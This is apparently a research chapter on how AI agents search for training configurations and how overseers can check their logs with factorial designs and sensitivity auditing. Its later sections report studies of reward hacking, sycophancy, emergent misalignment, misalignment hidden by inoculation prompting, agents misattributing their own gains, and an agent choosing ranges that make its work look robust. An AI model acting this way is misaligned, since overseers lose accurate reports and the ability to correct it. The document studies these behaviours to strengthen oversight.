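In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for programs that select training documents. The agents wrote 1,200 programs and judged each by training 125-million-parameter models with four seeds. The researchers kept the program with the best validation score and the one with the best score on CORE, a group of 22 language tasks. They then used both, unchanged, for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

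The table compares each program with random selection from the same collection. The response is validation loss in bits per byte of text, so negative differences are improvements.

| Parameters | Program chosen for validation loss | Program chosen for CORE |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | −0.0009 | +0.0045 |
| 286 million | −0.0004 | −0.0003 |
| 537 million | −0.0004 | −0.0015 |
| 897 million | +0.0003 | −0.0012 |
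| 1.3 billion | +0.0010 | +0.0009 |

Meng and colleagues tested two AutoData programs, one chosen for validation loss and the other for CORE. They report that the better of the two at each size had the best validation loss from 125 to 897 million parameters, but neither program beat random selection at all four sizes. The program chosen for validation loss had lost its lead by 897 million. The one chosen for CORE looked worse than random at the size used for the search, then did better at the next three. At 1.3 billion, both were slightly worse than random, by about as much as random selection varied between seeds. The largest models also had 8 training tokens per parameter (excluding input embeddings) instead of 10, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of having less data per parameter. Improvements on CORE itself were not statistically significant.

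Larger differences were much more stable. A standard quality filter called DCLM made validation loss worse than random selection by 0.047 at the smallest size and 0.044 at the largest. Three human-designed methods came in the same order at all five sizes, all behind random selection. (The validation text came from the same collection as the random sample, which may have favoured random selection.)

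### An agent trained to extrapolate

Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLLMResearch*, trained an agent to use experiments that need little compute to choose settings for ones that need a lot. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter language model, proposed up to five configurations and got each result from a table of completed runs. The tasks covered architecture, pretraining hyperparameters, reinforcement learning and data mixtures.

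Guo and colleagues measured *regret*, the gap between the best configuration the agent found and the best known one, divided by the gap between the best and worst configurations. Average regret on the large-scale experiments fell from 0.247 before training to 0.035 afterwards. The trained agent also did better than reusing the best small-scale settings unchanged, which suggests that it had learned something about how good settings change with scale.

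In one test, the agent chose a learning rate for a model with 537 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, after seeing runs that used less compute. The untrained agent assumed that more data called for a higher rate and chose 0.0055. The trained agent took into account that larger models tend to need lower rates, chose 0.00195 and got a loss 0.67% lower. Its written reasoning was weaker than its choice, because it placed the answer between the best rates for models of 268 and 429 million parameters, although the new model was larger than both.

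The agent did worse when the researchers trained it only on reinforcement-learning experiments whose best setting was the worst one in the test. It recovered once they added examples that were less misleading. An older method that learned from the same misleading experiments had a regret of about 0.43.

Only the architecture and data-mixture tasks moved to larger models, and the data-mixture task went from 3 to 7 billion parameters. In the pretraining task, the high-compute runs used more data, but none used a larger model than the largest in the low-compute runs. The reinforcement-learning task kept the model at 3 billion parameters and changed the data set and number of examples. In the architecture task, the agent learned to prefer the middle of three widths and chose the middle width again for the larger model. That rule may partly reflect how the researchers laid out the options.

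### What a middle size adds

Across these experiments, large differences between options and trends in the best settings have transferred fairly well from small models to large ones. Exact hyperparameter values, small improvements and rankings of close competitors have transferred much less reliably. An effect is likely to keep its direction if it is large compared with its interaction with scale, but estimating that interaction requires experiments at more than one model size.

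Testing a component at a second model size gives an estimate of how its effect changes with scale. Suppose a component lowers the loss by 0.020 in a model with 50 million parameters and by 0.012 in one with 500 million, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.002. If the benefit keeps falling by the same amount for each tenfold increase in size, it will be 0.004 at 5 billion parameters, with a standard error of √5 × 0.002, or about 0.0045. The component might therefore help or do harm at that size, whereas an overseer with only the first result would probably have expected a clear benefit.

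Testing a third model size can show whether a trend is steady. In AutoData, the program chosen for CORE scored 0.0045 worse than random selection at the smallest size and 0.0003 better at the next. Extrapolating from those two sizes would have predicted a growing advantage, but the advantage had already begun to shrink at 897 million parameters.

Adding a middle size takes a lot of compute, and *DataDecide* suggests that this is not always the best use of it. A team that only wants to choose between data sets may do as well with one comparison at the largest size its compute allows. A middle size is more useful when a decision depends on whether an effect changes with scale, such as whether to remove a component from a large model because it seemed useless in a small one. The team could rerun only the configurations that differ in that component, rather than the whole factorial, with enough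 seeds to detect a change in the effect.

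## What does the record of an AI-run training search show?

When AI agents search for a better training configuration, they log the changes they try and the score each one gets. A log can cover hundreds of training runs, so an overseer might take it as a ready-made map of how training responds to changes.

These logs are accumulating quickly. Zhou, Wang and colleagues note in *Athanor* (2026) that AI systems now write most of the code at AI companies and that agents are doing more and more of the research. On one task that Ning and colleagues studied, ten specialist agents working in parallel completed about 18 trials an hour, compared with about two for a single agent.

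### The keep-or-revert loop

Several well-documented searches use the same simple loop:

1. The agent reads the results so far and proposes a change.
2. It edits the code, trains a model and measures the score.
3. It compares the score with the best one so far.
4. If the new score is better, the agent keeps the change, and the edited code becomes the new baseline. Otherwise it restores the old code.
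5. It starts again with another proposal.

The best-known example is *autoresearch*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran in March 2026 on nanochat, a project for training small language models cheaply. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent's changes included sharpening attention that had been too diffuse and adjusting the optimiser, the weight decay schedule and the starting weights.

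The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied its changes to a 24-layer one. nanochat's *Leaderboard* tracks how long a machine with eight graphics processors takes to train a model that beats GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, on the CORE tasks. The changes cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, mostly because the new recipe needed about 8% less training data per parameter. Karpathy later reported on Hacker News, a discussion site, that a second round had cut the time to 1.65 hours, partly through architectural changes.

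Karpathy claimed in the leaderboard notes that the first set of changes "easily translated" from 12 layers to 24. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), he also described them as additive in the announcement.

The evidence that the whole package helps at 24 layers is strong. Seven identical runs of the previous recipe had CORE scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677 and averaged 0.2571. Three failed to beat GPT-2's 0.2565. Five runs of the new recipe averaged 0.2690. If the new recipe is about as noisy as the old one, the difference is roughly four standard errors.

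This result doesn't show that each of the 20 changes transferred. Some may do nothing at 24 layers, or do harm that the others outweigh. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that the batch size tuned for 12 layers didn't transfer to a 26-layer model, where a batch size twice as large worked better.

### What would establish additivity?

The total gain can't establish that the changes are additive, and neither can the gains in the log. Let b₀ be the original configuration and b₁ to bₘ the baselines after each kept change. If f is the loss, the log records a gain for change j of

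gⱼ = f(bⱼ₋₁) − f(bⱼ)

Adding up the recorded gains cancels every term except the first and last:

g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ = f(b₀) − f(bₘ)

The recorded gains therefore always add up to the total improvement, even if the changes interact strongly. In the invented warmup example, suppose an agent starts with the low learning rate and short warmup, at a loss of 3.20. Lengthening the warmup lowers the loss by 0.02, and then raising the learning rate lowers it by another 0.18. These gains add up to the full improvement of 0.20, although the two factors have a large interaction.

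To test additivity, someone would have to run combinations that the search skipped. With 20 changes, a partial check would take 22 configurations: the original, each change alone and all 20 together. A resolution V design would estimate all 190 two-factor interactions in 512 runs. At the agent's pace of 700 runs in two days, that would take about 35 hours, without repeats to measure seed noise. The results would apply only to the 12-layer model.

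### Why a good search can leave a poor map

A keep-or-revert search is an *adaptive* one-at-a-time experiment, because its baseline moves whenever a change succeeds.

Adaptive experiments can be very good at finding improvements. Frey and Wang (2006) analysed one kind mathematically in *Adaptive One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation and Expected Value of Improvement* and found that it captures a large share of the possible improvement if experimental error is not large compared with the main effects. On average, it also beats resolution III fractional factorials when interactions are not small. It can exploit an interaction because it tests each new change together with the changes it has already kept.

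The warmup example shows the advantage. An agent can start from any of the four combinations and try the two factors in either order, which makes eight possible searches. Six end at the best loss, 3.00, and two end at 3.18. An experimenter who ran all four combinations but chose each level by its main effect would also end at 3.18, because a high learning rate slightly raises the loss on average.

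However, the agent running a search needs to know only whether each change helps when it is tested, while an overseer may need to know what each change contributes to the final configuration. In the search that gained 0.02 from warmup and then 0.18 from the learning rate, warmup looks almost dispensable from the log, but shortening it in the final configuration would raise the loss by 0.40. The log doesn't show this because the agent never ran the high learning rate with a short warmup.

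Rejected changes have the same problem. If the agent had tried the high learning rate first, the loss would have risen to 3.40 and the agent would have reverted the change. After lengthening the warmup, it would have had to try the high rate again to discover that it now helped. In Karpathy's run, the agent rejected about 680 changes, many of them after comparing them with baselines it later replaced.

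### How luck inflates the recorded gains

The calculations so far assume that each score is exact. In practice, scores vary by chance, so an agent that keeps whichever run scores best also tends to keep the luckiest runs.

If an agent tries 100 changes that don't affect the loss, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best score will on average be about 0.025 (2.5 standard deviations) better than the true loss. The log would show this as a gain, but it would disappear if someone reran the winning configuration with new seeds.

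The agent would also record several separate improvements on the way. The first useless change has a one in two chance of beating the baseline's score, the next has a one in three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of kept changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

Luck can also make the agent reject good changes. Once the recorded best score is 0.025 better than the configuration's average, a change that lowers the average loss by 0.01 has only about a 7% chance of beating that score in a single run.

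By the same calculation, 700 useless changes would produce about six recorded improvements. Karpathy's agent kept about 20, and together they also improved the new runs at 24 layers, so luck can't explain the whole result, though it could explain some of the individual changes. In another Hacker News thread, started by simonpure, a commenter noticed that the last kept improvement in a published autoresearch plot was a change of random seed from 42 to 137.

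In *Auto-research*, adlrocha points out that running hundreds of experiments on one validation set may select settings that suit that particular set, a risk Karpathy acknowledged. Checking for this requires new validation data, not just reruns with new seeds.

The search itself is also random. In *ALPHALAB*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the same instructions and data five times, with 50 experiments each time. The best validation losses, in bits per byte, were 0.964, 0.970, 1.006, 1.011 and 1.020. A keep-or-revert loop with the same model and the same number of experiments kept three changes and reached 1.020. The more elaborate system's average advantage over this loop was 0.026, but someone who compared the loop with only the best of the five searches would put the advantage at 0.056.

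Prime Intellect, an AI company, had similar difficulty distinguishing improvements from seed noise when it set agents to speed up the training of a small GPT model. For most runs it started at least three attempts, then continued the best one after 24 hours if it looked promising. This reduces the risk that one unlucky attempt will make an agent look bad, but it again favours lucky attempts.

### About a hundred changes to an image classifier

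*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) includes a table of every change in a keep-or-revert search, so readers can look for these problems in real results. Over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU hours, a language-model agent tested roughly 100 changes to an image classifier, one at a time. The classifier was an unusual transformer whose attention could compare the features the network computes but not different positions in the image. People wrote the brief and decided when to move to a harder benchmark. The agent chose the changes, wrote the code and decided what to keep.

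On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first change, which added feed-forward layers to the attention blocks, contributed 21.41 percentage points, or 79.5% of the gain. That figure accurately describes the gain at that step, but it would be a bad estimate of the effect of removing the layers from the later model. When the agent tried a deep network without them 38 trials later, accuracy fell by only 1.07 points, though this was not a clean ablation because the agent seems to have added depth to compensate.

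Many of the later gains were tiny. The agent kept 35 changes across all the benchmarks, and nine of them improved accuracy by 0.05 points or less. Four of those nine gained 0.01 points. Each standard CIFAR test set contains 10,000 images, so each of these four changes amounts to one more image classified correctly.

Gains this small could easily be chance, but nobody measured how much accuracy varied between seeds. Multi-seed sensitivity analysis was among the directions suggested in the brief, but the agent never proposed it. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this to "success-chasing", a preference for ideas close to the latest improvement. The keep-or-revert rule probably contributed too, because repeating the current best configuration would help show whether its score was lucky but couldn't produce a better configuration to keep.

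Some entries in the table are also hard to interpret. The agent discarded one change that scored 84.11% on CIFAR-100, a version of the benchmark with 100 classes. That score was 2.77 points above the baseline and higher than the eventual winner's in the same kind of test. The table doesn't include a reason. The run may have been longer than the others, since several later entries list 100 passes through the data.

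In another case, a rejected change may have stayed in the code. The agent discarded larger kernels (the patches of an image that a layer reads at once) in trial 49. In trial 56, it gained 0.25 points by making sure the kernels were the original size, which is described as a fix in the paper's summary. If the larger kernels did remain in place, the agent tested several changes against a different baseline than intended.

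Three training choices had the opposite effect when the agent moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 and from a model with 5.8 million weights to one with 22 million.

| Choice | CIFAR-10, smaller model | CIFAR-100, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup, which trains on blends of two images | Turning it off, with a similar method, gained 0.68 points | Turning on a mild version gained 0.77 |
| Label smoothing, which discourages complete certainty | Turning it off gained 0.13 | Turning it on gained 0.30 |
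| Drop path, which skips parts of the network at random during training | Turning it off gained 0.46 | Turning it off lost 0.60 |

The agent had carried its old settings over to the larger model and retuned them only after a person told it to. The model's size, the number of classes and other details of how the agent trained and tested the models changed together, so the table can't show which of them caused the reversals. The label-smoothing result on CIFAR-10 is also small enough to be doubtful. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings when those conditions change.

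They also argue that the loop narrowed the search more than the agent did. The agent could not keep several promising designs at once, or combine two ideas that had each failed alone, so it would have missed any pair of changes that helped only together, however capable it was.

### A change that depended on the learning rate

Interactions of this kind can also affect commercial systems. In *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, Wu and Hsieh (2026) used agents to improve the model that ranks search results on a large travel website. The model reads five histories of each user's behaviour. The agents proposed joining them into one long sequence, but this performed worse than the human-designed version. The agents then suspected the learning rate, which they had kept from that version, and cut it to a fifth of its value partway through training.

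The scores below measure how well each version predicts clicks and bookings, as an improvement over an older model in hundredths of a point of AUC. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.)

| | Inherited learning rate | Reduced learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate histories | +0.118 | Not reported |
| One long sequence | +0.068 | +0.159 |

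A team that stopped after the first test would have rejected the long sequence. Wu and Hsieh argue that running experiments that took few resources made it practical to check another explanation first, and the result supports them. But the separate histories were not tested at the reduced learning rate, so it is unclear how much of the final gain came from the long sequence. If the reduction had helped the separate histories just as much, they would have reached +0.209 and still been the better design.

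Each figure comes from a single run, and Wu and Hsieh did not estimate the noise. The website's online tests each bundled many changes together, so they could show whether a bundle worked for real users but not which changes were responsible.

The agents' descriptions of their own changes were not always reliable either. Some bugs improved the score, for example by accidentally making the model larger. An agent might then credit a new type of layer with a gain that came from the extra size. Wu and Hsieh conclude that people need to audit the code as well as the scores.

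### What fuller records add

For each of their 1,197 trials, Ning and colleagues recorded the hypothesis, a summary of the code changes, the score, the running time and the reason for any failure. The agents kept 45 changes, and another 592 trials ran properly but didn't improve the best score. The remaining 560 crashed or broke a rule, such as a limit on file size or a minimum accuracy. An overseer can use these failures to help find where the workable region ends.

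The records also link each trial to the earlier one it built on. In one task, an agent rewrote the attention code to make training faster. Later trials used the time saved to train on more data, which produced the largest single jump in the CORE score. A list of separate gains would have undervalued the rewrite, because most of its benefit appeared in later trials. The final change in that task raised CORE from 0.2241 to 0.2244. Karpathy's seven identical runs differed by as much as 0.0165, though with a larger model, so this gain is probably indistinguishable from noise.

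Access to the records also improved the search. In a test of 200 trials, agents that could read earlier results found 16 improvements, while agents that could see only the current best score found three. Ning and colleagues ran each version once, so the exact difference is uncertain.

Zhou and colleagues built a system that records the full training history of every model. Four agents spent 104 hours turning a raw language model with 4 billion weights into a general assistant, and they could start new training from any model they had already produced. The effect of a training method depends on the model it starts from, so Zhou and colleagues argue that a model's score is useful only alongside its full history. The campaign's records cover 500 jobs and 255 full evaluations.

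They also kept a second set of tests that the agents didn't know existed. The score rose from 15.9 to 67.3 on the visible tests and from 9.2 to 48.2 on the hidden ones, so the improvement did not come only from choosing models that happened to suit the visible tests. The developer's own assistant version of the model scored 66.5 on the visible tests and 47.9 on the hidden ones. These differences are too small to establish that the agents' model is better, especially since it scored slightly lower than the developer's, 66.1 against 66.4, under the test settings used during the search.

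The agents' complete records describe variations on one recipe in detail but contain little evidence about how a very different recipe would have performed. All four agents chose the same public collection of reasoning examples within the first hour. They later tried a few alternatives, which scored lower, and returned to the original recipe. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agents converged because they were copies of the same model and started with the same ideas.

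## What can an overseer learn by experimenting on an AI-built configuration?

A search log covers only the runs the agents chose to do, but an overseer with the code and some compute can do others. Suppose an agent hands over a configuration for a small language model, with a list of 12 changes it accepted during its search. Two of them are the high learning rate and long warmup from the invented example. The overseer wants to know what each change contributes and which changes depend on each other. Testing every combination would take 4,096 runs, but the overseer has compute for only about 40.

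### Twelve changes in 32 runs

The overseer labels the changes A to M, skipping I, and codes each as +1 if accepted and −1 if reverted. The 32 runs cover every combination of A to E, and products of their signs set the other seven changes:

F = ABC, G = ABD, H = ABE, J = ACD, K = ACE, L = ADE, M = BCD

This is a resolution IV design, so no main effect shares a contrast with a two-factor interaction. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, the standard error of a contrast is 2 × 0.01/√32, or about 0.0035.

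The 32 runs give an average and 31 contrasts. The main effects use 12 contrasts, leaving 19. The interactions between the 66 pairs of changes share only 15 of those, with four or five pairs to a contrast. The last four contrasts contain only interactions among three or more changes, so they give a rough estimate of the noise if such interactions are small.

Let A be the learning rate and B the warmup, and suppose their shared contrast comes out at −0.19. The aliases are

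AB = CF = DG = EH = JM

Any of these five pairs could be responsible. The overseer suspects AB because learning rate and warmup often interact. To check, the overseer compares the four combinations with A and B each on or off, leaving the other ten changes on. One of the four is the delivered configuration, which is already among the 32 runs, so the check needs three new runs.

| Configuration | Loss if AB is responsible | Loss if another pair is |
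|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Learning rate reverted | 3.08 | 2.89 |
| Warmup reverted | 3.30 | 3.11 |
| Both reverted | 3.10 | 3.10 |

Both columns are consistent with the main effects estimated from the 32 runs, but they imply opposite decisions about reverting the learning rate. With one seed per combination, the interaction estimated from these four runs has a standard error of 0.01, which is small enough to detect an interaction of 0.19. To detect one of 0.012, like those Sengupta found, the overseer would need the precision of the original design, which takes eight seeds per combination.

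If AB does not cause the effect, four candidate pairs remain. The overseer could also repeat all 32 runs with the learning rate's high and low settings swapped, which separates each of the learning rate's 11 pair interactions from the other pairs.

If a company only wants to know whether it can remove change C, the overseer can skip the factorial, revert C in the delivered configuration and train again. None of the 32 runs tests this directly, because the closest ones differ from the delivered configuration in four changes. One rerun is enough if the effect is large. Detecting a loss difference of 0.01 with 80% probability takes about 16 seeds per configuration, and detecting a difference of 0.02 with the same probability takes about four.

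### What the 32 runs cannot reach

The 12 factors came from the agent's own list. No contrast measures the effects of settings that stayed the same in every run, including ones the agent inherited and never mentioned. Sengupta's faulty normalisation code, for example, gave the model access to the next token only at a particular width. Width was not one of the five factors, and tests on narrower models missed the fault. Sengupta exposed it by changing later tokens in a text and checking whether earlier predictions changed, which should never happen. An overseer can run checks like this on any configuration without knowing which factor to suspect.

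An item on the list may also combine several changes. *Bioalignment* (2026) reports experiments that trained a language model to look more favourably on biological systems. The gain on the paper's scale rose from 0.028 to 0.067 when the rank of the adapter (the small set of extra weights that the training adjusts) doubled. The paper suggests that the extra capacity helped, but the learning rate doubled at the same time. Four runs that varied rank and learning rate separately would have shown which mattered. The settings marked as defaults also score 0.082 in one part of the results and 0.028 in another. That gap is larger than the effect credited to rank, so the comparison probably omits another factor.

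Some settings have an effect only when another is on. Theodorakopoulos, Stahl and Lindauer (2024), in *Hyperparameter Importance Analysis for Multi-Objective AutoML*, call these conditional hyperparameters. For example, the number of experts each token uses has no effect in a model without expert layers. Suppose raising that number lowers the loss by 0.04 when the experts are on. Its main effect averages the runs with and without experts, so it is only −0.02, and the other half appears as an interaction. The overseer could look only at the 16 runs with experts, but within that half of the design, main effects can no longer be separated from interactions between pairs of settings.

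Abrupt failures are the hardest to foresee. In the simplified model of training described earlier, each step multiplies the remaining loss by (1 − ηh)². Suppose the curvature h is 100. Learning rates of 0.005 and 0.015 both give a multiplier of 0.25, so after 100 steps almost no loss remains. A midpoint run at 0.010 does even better. All three results look safe, and a curve fitted to them would be flat. But at 0.021 the multiplier is 1.21, and after 100 steps the loss is about 190 million times its starting value.

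Finding such a boundary requires some runs to fail. If training works at 0.015 and diverges at 0.030, the overseer can test the midpoint and keep halving the interval, which locates the boundary to within about 0.0005 after five runs. This assumes that training fails everywhere above the boundary. The result also applies only to the batch size, architecture and other settings used in those runs, since changing them may change the curvature.

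Sengupta ran into another abrupt failure in the code that assigns tokens to experts. When the selected scores were extremely small, the outputs were still finite but the gradients were not. Replaying the batch that caused the failure revealed a number too small for the computer to represent. A fault like this may stop a long run even if it never appears in 32 short ones.

### Do such maps cover behaviour as well as loss?

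They can. The same 32 models could supply maps of loss, training time, fairness and harmful answers, with extra testing but no extra training.

Theodorakopoulos and colleagues developed a way to analyse two responses together. They rescale each one to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

Y = w₁O₁ + w₂O₂

They then fit a surrogate to Y and use functional ANOVA to calculate each hyperparameter's importance. They repeat this for many weightings, which they take from the configurations that no other configuration beats on both responses. Their tests pair accuracy with training time, energy use or a measure of unequal treatment between groups.

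The range of weightings matters because a single weighting can hide a trade-off. Suppose a change lowers the rescaled loss by 0.2 and raises the rescaled rate of harmful answers by 0.2. With equal weights, the two effects cancel and the change's calculated importance is zero, although it may be the change the overseer most needs to know about. Looking at the loss and the rate of harmful answers separately avoids this.

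*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) measured fairness in a much larger experiment. It used *multiverse analysis*, a method from psychology that repeats an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices to see whether the conclusion holds. The models predicted which low-income Americans have public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as which people to leave out of the training data and how to group ages, gave 61,440 combinations. The response was the largest gap in error rates between racial groups, from 0 (equal) to 1.

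The scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They were only weakly correlated with the models' performance, so choosing the best-performing model would not have determined how fair it was. The most influential decision was how to balance the split between training and test data, which accounted for 37.5% of the variance. Its interaction with the cutoff for the final decision accounted for another 31.3%, and the cutoff alone for 8.1%. One cutoff gave the least fair models under one way of splitting the data and the fairest, on average, under the others. Few developers would think of the split as a fairness decision, so a list of factors could easily omit it.

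Simson and colleagues also kept each model fixed and evaluated it in 28 ways, for instance by merging minority groups or testing only people in one city. For 94.5% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. One typical model scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. Part of this instability probably comes from how the standard score is defined, as the largest gap between any two groups. The smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a few people could determine the score.

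Far fewer runs were enough to identify the few dominant decisions. When Simson and colleagues analysed random samples of 1% of the combinations, about 614 each, the importance scores had an average correlation of 0.996 with the full results. The rank correlation was only 0.53, so small samples did not reliably rank the remaining decisions.

An overseer can also apply global sensitivity analysis to a finished model, treating facts about a person as the factors. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, use four Sobol indices per input because inputs such as race and postcode are correlated. If a lending model uses postcode but not race, the indices for race that exclude its correlation with other inputs are zero, but those that include it may be large.

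### Experiments on misaligned behaviour

Several recent experiments varied training choices and measured behaviour that developers want to prevent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven versions of *consistency training*, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts. The study crossed these methods with seven models and four kinds of deliberately trained misbehaviour, for a total of 602 runs.

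The table shows two of the methods. One trains the model to give the same answer whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue, and the other trains its internal activations to match. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the rate of misbehaviour, averaged over 20 runs.

| Misbehaviour | Matching activations | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (passing a test without doing the task) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
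| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) | +18.8 | +10.0 |

All the figures passed the paper's significance test except those for misleading patterns and the +10.0 for sycophancy. An overseer who measured only reward hacking would have judged the safety method very successful and missed the rise in sycophancy. The effect on sycophancy also depended on the starting model. Methods that train on a model's own selected or revised answers changed sycophancy by an average of +19.8 points in base Llama models and −0.2 points in versions already trained to follow instructions.

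In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) effectively ran a two-factor factorial experiment. A student model learned to match a teacher's predictions on answers that either the teacher or a different model had written. The teacher and the model that wrote the answers were each misaligned on one narrow kind of request.

| Student's misaligned answers | Answers written by the medical tutor | Answers written by the sports summariser |
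|---|---|---|
| Teacher misaligned on medical tutoring | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Teacher misaligned on sports summaries | 12.8% | 16.4% |

Changing the teacher moved the average rate by about 38 points, while changing who wrote the answers moved it by about one. All four cells used the same prompts, so this comparison did not measure their effect. The topic of the prompts did matter in another test with a different model, where replacing general prompts with mathematics problems cut the student's misalignment from 71.5% to roughly 30%.

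The prompts used for testing can matter even more. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary conversations and insecure computer code. With ordinary test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as code, the rate was 22.3% after training on 20% insecure code and 25.0% after training on 90%. On some questions, misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share of insecure code, or peaked at a middle share and then fell. An experiment that tested only two shares and averaged the results over all questions would have missed both patterns.

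Another set of experiments tested *inoculation prompting*, a way to train on flawed examples without teaching the flaw. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the AI company Anthropic, added to each training prompt an instruction that openly asked for the bad behaviour, then removed the instruction at test time. They tried this in four settings, mostly with at least five seeds. In one setting, every training example was a reward hack, yet with two of the four instructions the model wrote correct code more often than before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, which rules out the explanation that any difference between training and test prompts would help.

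The method was sensitive to wording. In the sycophancy setting, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective. An experiment that only turned the inoculation prompt on or off would not show this, and its result would depend on the wording chosen.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in production reinforcement learning, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that some of the misalignment may only be hidden. They used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When they repeated that exact prompt at test time, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the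 time if GPT-4.1 had written them. The second case is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model also trains on its own answers.

The overseer with 32 trained models should treat the test prompt as another factor and test every model with several kinds of prompt, including some that resemble the training data. This requires no further training. The overseer should also check how much the results depend on the scoring rule. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the cutoff score for counting an answer as misaligned from 50 to 90. The misalignment rates changed, but the pattern before and after training stayed the same in all four models.

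### How many answers does rare behaviour take?

Loss is an average over millions of tokens, so one model gives a precise value. A rare behaviour is much harder to measure. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, this is about 23,500 per group. The experiments above used far fewer. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from three models, or 2,400 in all. After they tried to repair a misaligned model with 10,000 examples of good behaviour, 0.41% of its answers to code-formatted questions were still misaligned, which is about ten answers. Even a clean result of zero in 2,400 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12%.

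The factorial design lets the overseer use the same answers to test all 12 changes. If the overseer collects 1,470 answers from each of the 32 models, or about 47,000 in total, each half of a contrast contains about 23,500.

The formula ignores differences between seeds. If the true rate varies between otherwise identical models with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the power of that design falls from 80% to about 50%. Restoring 80% power with the same number of answers per model would take 64 models. Collecting more answers from the original 32 would help less, because it would measure those models more precisely but give no information about other seeds.

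Grading errors increase the number of answers the overseer needs. Language models usually do the grading, and if the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers, the overseer has to distinguish flag rates of roughly 0.6% and 0.7%, which takes about 100,000 answers per group. People could review only the flagged answers, which would remove many false alarms but wouldn't recover the cases the grader missed.

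### Who chose the factors?

All these methods take the list of factors, the ranges and the response as given. *Sensitivity auditing* examines how someone chose them. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) describes it as extending sensitivity analysis to the whole modelling process, including motives, power relations and hidden assumptions. It grew out of the use of models in public policy, but *unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* argues that it can apply to any number used to inform policy.

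Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, set out seven rules and illustrated them with cases in which the inputs were a bigger problem than the calculation. A safety model for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain used a range of 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year for the rate at which water seeped through the rock. Evidence from the site later suggested about three metres a year, and no analysis within the original range could have shown the effect of seepage that fast.

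A Dutch institute estimated that overhead power lines caused 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year. A later review identified 35 assumptions behind the estimate. The most influential was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The assumptions that mattered most also tended to have the weakest support.

The table adapts the seven rules to an analysis that an AI system designed and ran on its own configuration.

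| Rule | Question for the overseer |
|---|---|
| Check for rhetorical use of modelling | Could any result have changed the recommendation? |
| Hunt for assumptions | Which settings stayed fixed in every run, and who decided that? |
| Detect artificially small uncertainty | Do the ranges include settings that a team might really use? |
| Find sensitive assumptions before others do | Has anyone tried to overturn the result with new seeds, data or prompts? |
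| Aim for transparency | Can someone else repeat the runs from the code and data? |
| Do the right sums | Is loss the response that matters for this decision? |
| Focus on the key question and explore all the assumptions | Did the analysis vary everything relevant together? |

An analysis can pass every statistical check and still mislead. If the agent varies the learning rate by only 1% in each direction, the sensitivity index will be close to zero, which is accurate but almost useless. The agent could do this without intending to deceive anyone. A system trained to produce work that people accept may settle on factors and ranges that make its work look robust, just as Simson and colleagues could make an unfair model look fair by changing only the evaluation.

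The overseer, or someone independent of the agent, can choose the response and ranges before the runs begin. They can add factors the agent didn't propose, including a dummy change that does nothing and a planted change with a known effect, to check whether the analysis estimates both effects correctly. The agent can also commit to predictions for combinations the overseer picks afterwards and runs separately. A second copy of the same model would be a weak reviewer, since it may overlook the same things.

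Auditing can go beyond training choices. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) applies it to the inside of a language model to test whether the model works reliably for its intended use. But more scrutiny is not always better. Saltelli and colleagues point out that interested parties can hide uncertainty or exaggerate it, as tobacco companies did about the harms of smoking. Endless demands for further runs could block a reasonable change in the same way.

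### Is reliable dependence enough without a mechanism?

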